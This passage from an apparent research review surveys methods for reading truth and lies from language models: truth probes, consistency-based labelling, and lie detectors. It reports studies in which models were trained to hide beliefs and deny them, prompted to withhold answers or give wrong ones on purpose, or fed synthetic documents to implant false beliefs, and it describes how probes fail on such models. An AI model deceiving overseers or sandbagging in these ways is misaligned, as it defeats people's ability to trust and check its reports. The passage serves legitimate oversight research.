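Longer training on varied texts can spread a fact much further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model often applied the claim in indirectly related tasks and defended it when challenged, whereas a leading editing method failed to produce coherent beliefs. Long training can change the gradients, so this result does not contradict the theorem. The documents also covered the claim's background and consequences, so the model didn't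 have to derive all of these from a single statement.

### Reading a model and fine-tuning it

CCS and truth probing train only a probe and leave the language model's weights unchanged, so neither the collapse theorem nor the gradient measurements are evidence against them. Both methods depend on how the model's activations represent logic at its current weights.

Elicitation that fine-tunes the model is at greater risk. Developers might train the model to answer honestly on simple questions that people can label, hoping it will also answer negated and compound questions honestly. If the gradients are as similar as Chang and colleagues measured, raising the model's confidence in true affirmative statements could also raise its confidence in their false negations.

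Training on both a statement and its negation can prevent this, but it requires a larger update. If their gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.85, the smallest update that raises the statement's score by 1 and lowers the negation's by 1 is about 3.7 times as large as the smallest update that raises the statement's score by 1 with no constraint on the negation's. Developers would also have to supply and test examples of conjunctions and other compound forms, rather than assume that training on the parts is enough.

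Fine-tuning may also change the knowledge that people want to elicit. Slocum and colleagues found that linear probes often failed to distinguish false claims implanted through documents from genuine knowledge, except when the claims contradicted basic facts about the world. If the labels used for fine-tuning contain mistakes, a probe applied afterwards might classify those mistakes as the model's own knowledge. Developers could keep a copy of the original model, run the same probe on both versions, and look for statements that it classifies differently.

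## What elicitation can achieve when logical structure is only partly represented

Experimenters can make some progress on elicitation even when models don't represent logic fully systematically. They can train probes on more varied material, impose consistency on a model's answers instead of its activations, or treat a probe as one fallible signal among several. All three have had some success, though mostly on questions whose answers people already know.

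### Training on more datasets

If a probe fails because its training data are too narrow, broader data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, such as trivia questions, summaries and story endings. Each dataset contained correct and incorrect outputs. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions, but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Training on 41 datasets, all from different kinds of task than those eight, raised that average to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for difference in means.

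The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This suggests the extra datasets helped by ruling out features that match truth in only some of them. However, a probe with 70% accuracy still gets three verdicts in ten wrong, and the advantage of probes over simpler methods varied. Asking Llama-2-7B-Chat whether each output was correct gave 65% accuracy. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the best probe was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than this kind of questioning. In Mistral-7B, a base model, the best probe reached 77%, compared with 64% for the better of two methods that used only the model's outputs.

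### What rewording does to the activations

More training data can help only if the activations already separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this separation remains when the wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged the words ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score could not come from a mismatch between training and test sentences.

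To measure how unusual each version looked to the model, they used its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token).

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and equals 8 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/8. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear and non-linear probes both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements, but their scores fell as perplexity rose. The model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse. Greater size did not prevent the decline, which was steepest in Llama 70B and almost absent in Gemma 3 4B. The decline remained when Haller and colleagues kept only questions that the model normally answered correctly.

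They conclude that models store knowledge in a form that depends on surface wording. Another possibility is that the model can't interpret some of the altered sentences, and so has no judgment of their truth to represent. This is plausible for heavy typos but less so for translation, which lowered AUROC considerably while hardly changing perplexity. However, errors by the translation software may have made some labels wrong.

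Negation was an exception, since non-linear probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as probes did for the original statements. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not the models. The result supports the explanation based on training data, but these probes, like Laubrock's for negated statements, could have succeeded by reversing association.

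### Which kinds of truth share a direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which describes a range of truth directions from general to domain-specific, measured transfer between domains mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, but transfer varied widely:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
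| Sycophantic answers | Definitions | 0.60 |
| One of five types of truth | Sycophantic answers | about 0.55 |
| Statements by a "dishonest person" | Five types of truth | about 0.28 |

For the sycophancy data, the experimenters recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again after a user with expert credentials had suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's choice. Post-training seems to have made these lies harder to detect with ordinary truth probes. Transfer to sycophancy fell from 0.74 in both base models to 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model.

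When the experimenters removed the general directions, they still found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. This is good evidence for a spectrum, but the joint probe, trained on all the domains together, may not measure literal truth. In the last row of the table, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements break the instruction and count as lies. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on that dataset. To succeed on every dataset, the joint probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary conversations and below them under this prompt, so it must combine truth with what the user asked for. Someone trying to elicit knowledge wants only the truth.

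The transfer between ordinary types of truth may also be slightly inflated. The experimenters made false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", as in "Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit around the Sun". A probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would therefore gain some accuracy on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements.

### Making answers consistent instead of activations

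Another approach avoids the question of how activations represent logic. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for labels that fit together, using the score

U = α × P − I.

ICM calculates P, called mutual predictability, by having the model estimate the probability of each label given all the other labelled examples, then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. P is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept the model has learned. I counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true. The constant α sets the relative weight of P and I and usually starts at 50.

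These four claims are adapted from the paper's example: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a test is more harmless than working honestly, and working honestly is more harmless than cheating on a test. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
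| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first two rows are equally consistent, so logic cannot choose between them, but the model finds the first more predictable. The third row contains two contradictions, each of which counts twice because the formula compares every pair in both orders. Yet it has the best score. With α at 50, a contradiction costs only as much as lowering the probability of one label from 0.94 to 0.90. This explains why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone, and why they added a separate step to repair them:

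1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples that already have labels, and give it the label that the model considers most probable.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by *d*, keep it with probability exp(−*d*/T), where T falls as the search continues.

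With the published settings, the search initially has a 0.61 probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.02. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels.

### ICM against human labels

The table shows the test accuracy (%) of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different labels. The last column is for CCS probes, with the best layer chosen for each task.

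| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

ICM did nearly as well as training on the benchmarks' correct answers, and on assistant replies it did better than training on human annotators' labels. The gender task is the closest to the situation that motivates elicitation, because the model is much better at it than people are. Five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples and 54% on the training examples, which shows that consistent labels can be almost useless.

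When the logical requirement was removed from ICM, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on assistant replies the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is mainly responsible for the method's success, while logic mostly prevents this uniform labeling. The logical rules require only that two different answers cannot both be true, and that A cannot be better than B if B is better than A. ICM therefore needs far less systematicity than a truth probe does, and its results are weak evidence that models represent negation or conjunction systematically.

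ICM can find only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the "better" poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing, as they expected. A prominent but irrelevant feature could cause a more serious failure. Canavan and colleagues found that adding a sycophancy feature to mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods they tested by over 10 percentage points. A punctuation feature usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a grammatical tense feature usually by less than 2.

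### A theory of coherence and its limits

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why methods such as ICM work without outside labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 given answer 1) + …,

which equals the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. In their example, people choose sauces for burgers and for fries. The combination of mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent answer, even though mustard and ketchup are each more popular for their own food, at 0.35 compared with 0.3 for mayonnaise.

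The example also shows how coherence can reduce accuracy, because the most probable combination isn't always the one with the most correct parts. Suppose we have to guess one person's two choices and the probabilities are exactly right. Guessing mayonnaise twice gets 30% of the choices right on average, whereas guessing mustard and ketchup gets 35%.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a learner that has some labelled examples and also favours coherent answers. The bound is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best practical choice. They caution that the theorem covers worst cases and doesn't prove that coherence beats other ways of preventing overfitting. Their explanation of why coherence alone should work, without a separate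 term for accuracy on labelled examples, is a conjecture. ICM also differs slightly from the method they analyse, because it predicts each label from all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

The theorem's condition is the main difficulty for elicitation. Pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of human text, which contains mistakes that people share. When those mistakes are consistent with one another, a consistency test can't distinguish them from knowledge.

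In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to 100 school mathematics problems, each time using its other answers as context. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46%, but stopping at that round requires knowing the correct answers. On separate problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

### Lie detectors on models with hidden beliefs

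A probe that is too unreliable to settle what a model believes could still help an investigator decide where to look. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, separate this "weak hope" from the "strong hope" of making claims about a model's beliefs with, say, 95% confidence. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its reply.
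- The Apollo probe reads activations during the reply. Its training data are simple facts under prompts that call for honesty or deception.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- A classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions.

The first test used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Other prompts told the model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between model capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

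The second test used 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One version "believed" that its user was a woman. It translated the user's sentences into French with feminine endings, but said that it had no information about the user's gender. To check that these models were lying and had not just learned to repeat a false sentence, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose written reasoning revealed the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief would matter.

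The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest replies that it doesn't flag, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
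| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the lies in this test were ones that the written reasoning revealed.

AUROC falls less than balanced accuracy, especially for the Apollo probe, so part of the problem is the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set it so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger an alarm. They also found an error in the cut-off code released with the original Apollo probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73%.

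Training explains only part of the poor results. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the same behaviour about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they may not suit this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that the probe's decline came from training the belief into the model. All 13 models came from two closely related Qwen models, and lies that arise in ordinary training might look different. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods, but the weak hope plausible.

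Matching the probe to the type of deception may help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes with many pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and tested them on ten datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single replacement reached 0.72. Choosing the best prompt type for each dataset gave 0.80, but this is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose.

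### Reading an answer that a model withholds

A narrower question than "Is the model lying?" is which of several answers it recognises as correct. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a police technique in which a suspect sees a true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives. The language model reads a multiple-choice question, and the probe takes the activation at the end of each option. Its direction comes from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

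direction = average of (activation for the correct option − mean activation for the wrong options).

The option furthest along this direction counts as the recognised answer. This requires only that the model represent the correctness of options in roughly the same way across questions. It does not require negated sentences or a direction shared across sentence forms.

When eight models were prompted to hide what they knew, the probe identified the right option with 70% to 87% accuracy. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it scored 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It was 85% accurate on a model trained to give wrong answers deliberately. After Dingeto used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, accuracy on the affected questions fell from 85% to 39%, compared with 35% on questions whose answers the model had never known. The probe could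 thus help distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that no longer has it in a form the probe can read, but it cannot distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

These results look better than those for hidden beliefs, but the tasks differ. The probe selects among listed answers to factual questions, while the other detectors were applied to a model's denials about itself or its user. Accuracy also varied by layer in Gemma 2 9B, peaking in the middle layers and falling back towards the baseline near the output. Dingeto calls the method "reference-free", but its main version needs some questions with known answers. Ten were enough in one test. Training can also defeat such a readout, so a negative result does not prove that a model is hiding nothing.

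### Checks for any truth probe

Anyone who uses a truth probe can test it on several logical versions of the same facts before relying on it. The sentences need no new knowledge beyond the locations of a few cities:

| Form | True | False | Shortcut that the pair can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France | Reading association |
| "And" | Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy | Paris is in France and Rome is in Japan | Reading only the first part |
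| "Or" | Paris is in Japan or Rome is in Italy | Paris is in Japan or Rome is in Egypt | Reading only the first part |
| "None" | None of Paris, Lyon and Nice is in Japan | None of Paris, Lyon and Nice is in France | Reading the share of matching cities |
| "Exactly" | Exactly 2 of Paris, Lyon and Rome are in France | Exactly 1 of Paris, Lyon and Rome is in France | Estimating the share without comparing it with the number |

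A useful test would include many sentences of each form, half of them true, and proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model directly whether each sentence is true, and record its output scores as well as its answers, to check that it can judge each form.
2. Apply the probe to every form without changing its weights or cut-off. Then train a second probe on a balanced mixture of forms, to find out whether a shared direction exists that the first one missed.
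3. Repeat this at early, middle and late layers, not only where affirmative statements separate best.
4. Report accuracy alongside AUROC, to catch a badly placed cut-off.
5. Reword or translate some sentences, and add prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion.
6. Report AUROC separately for each form and layer. Scores of 0.95 on affirmative sentences and 0.05 on negated ones average 0.5, which looks like chance but is an almost complete inversion.

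Small tests can produce low scores by accident. For a probe that guesses, the standard error of AUROC with *m* true and *n* false sentences is about

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so about 95% of probes that guess at random would score between 0.39 and 0.61. A score below that range suggests an inversion if the sentences are reasonably independent and the user has not searched many layers for the lowest score.

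If the probe swaps true and false on a form missing from its training data, adding that form may fix it, as it did for negation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the probe scores near chance, the next step is to train a new one on that form alone to test whether the activations separate the form's true and false sentences at all.
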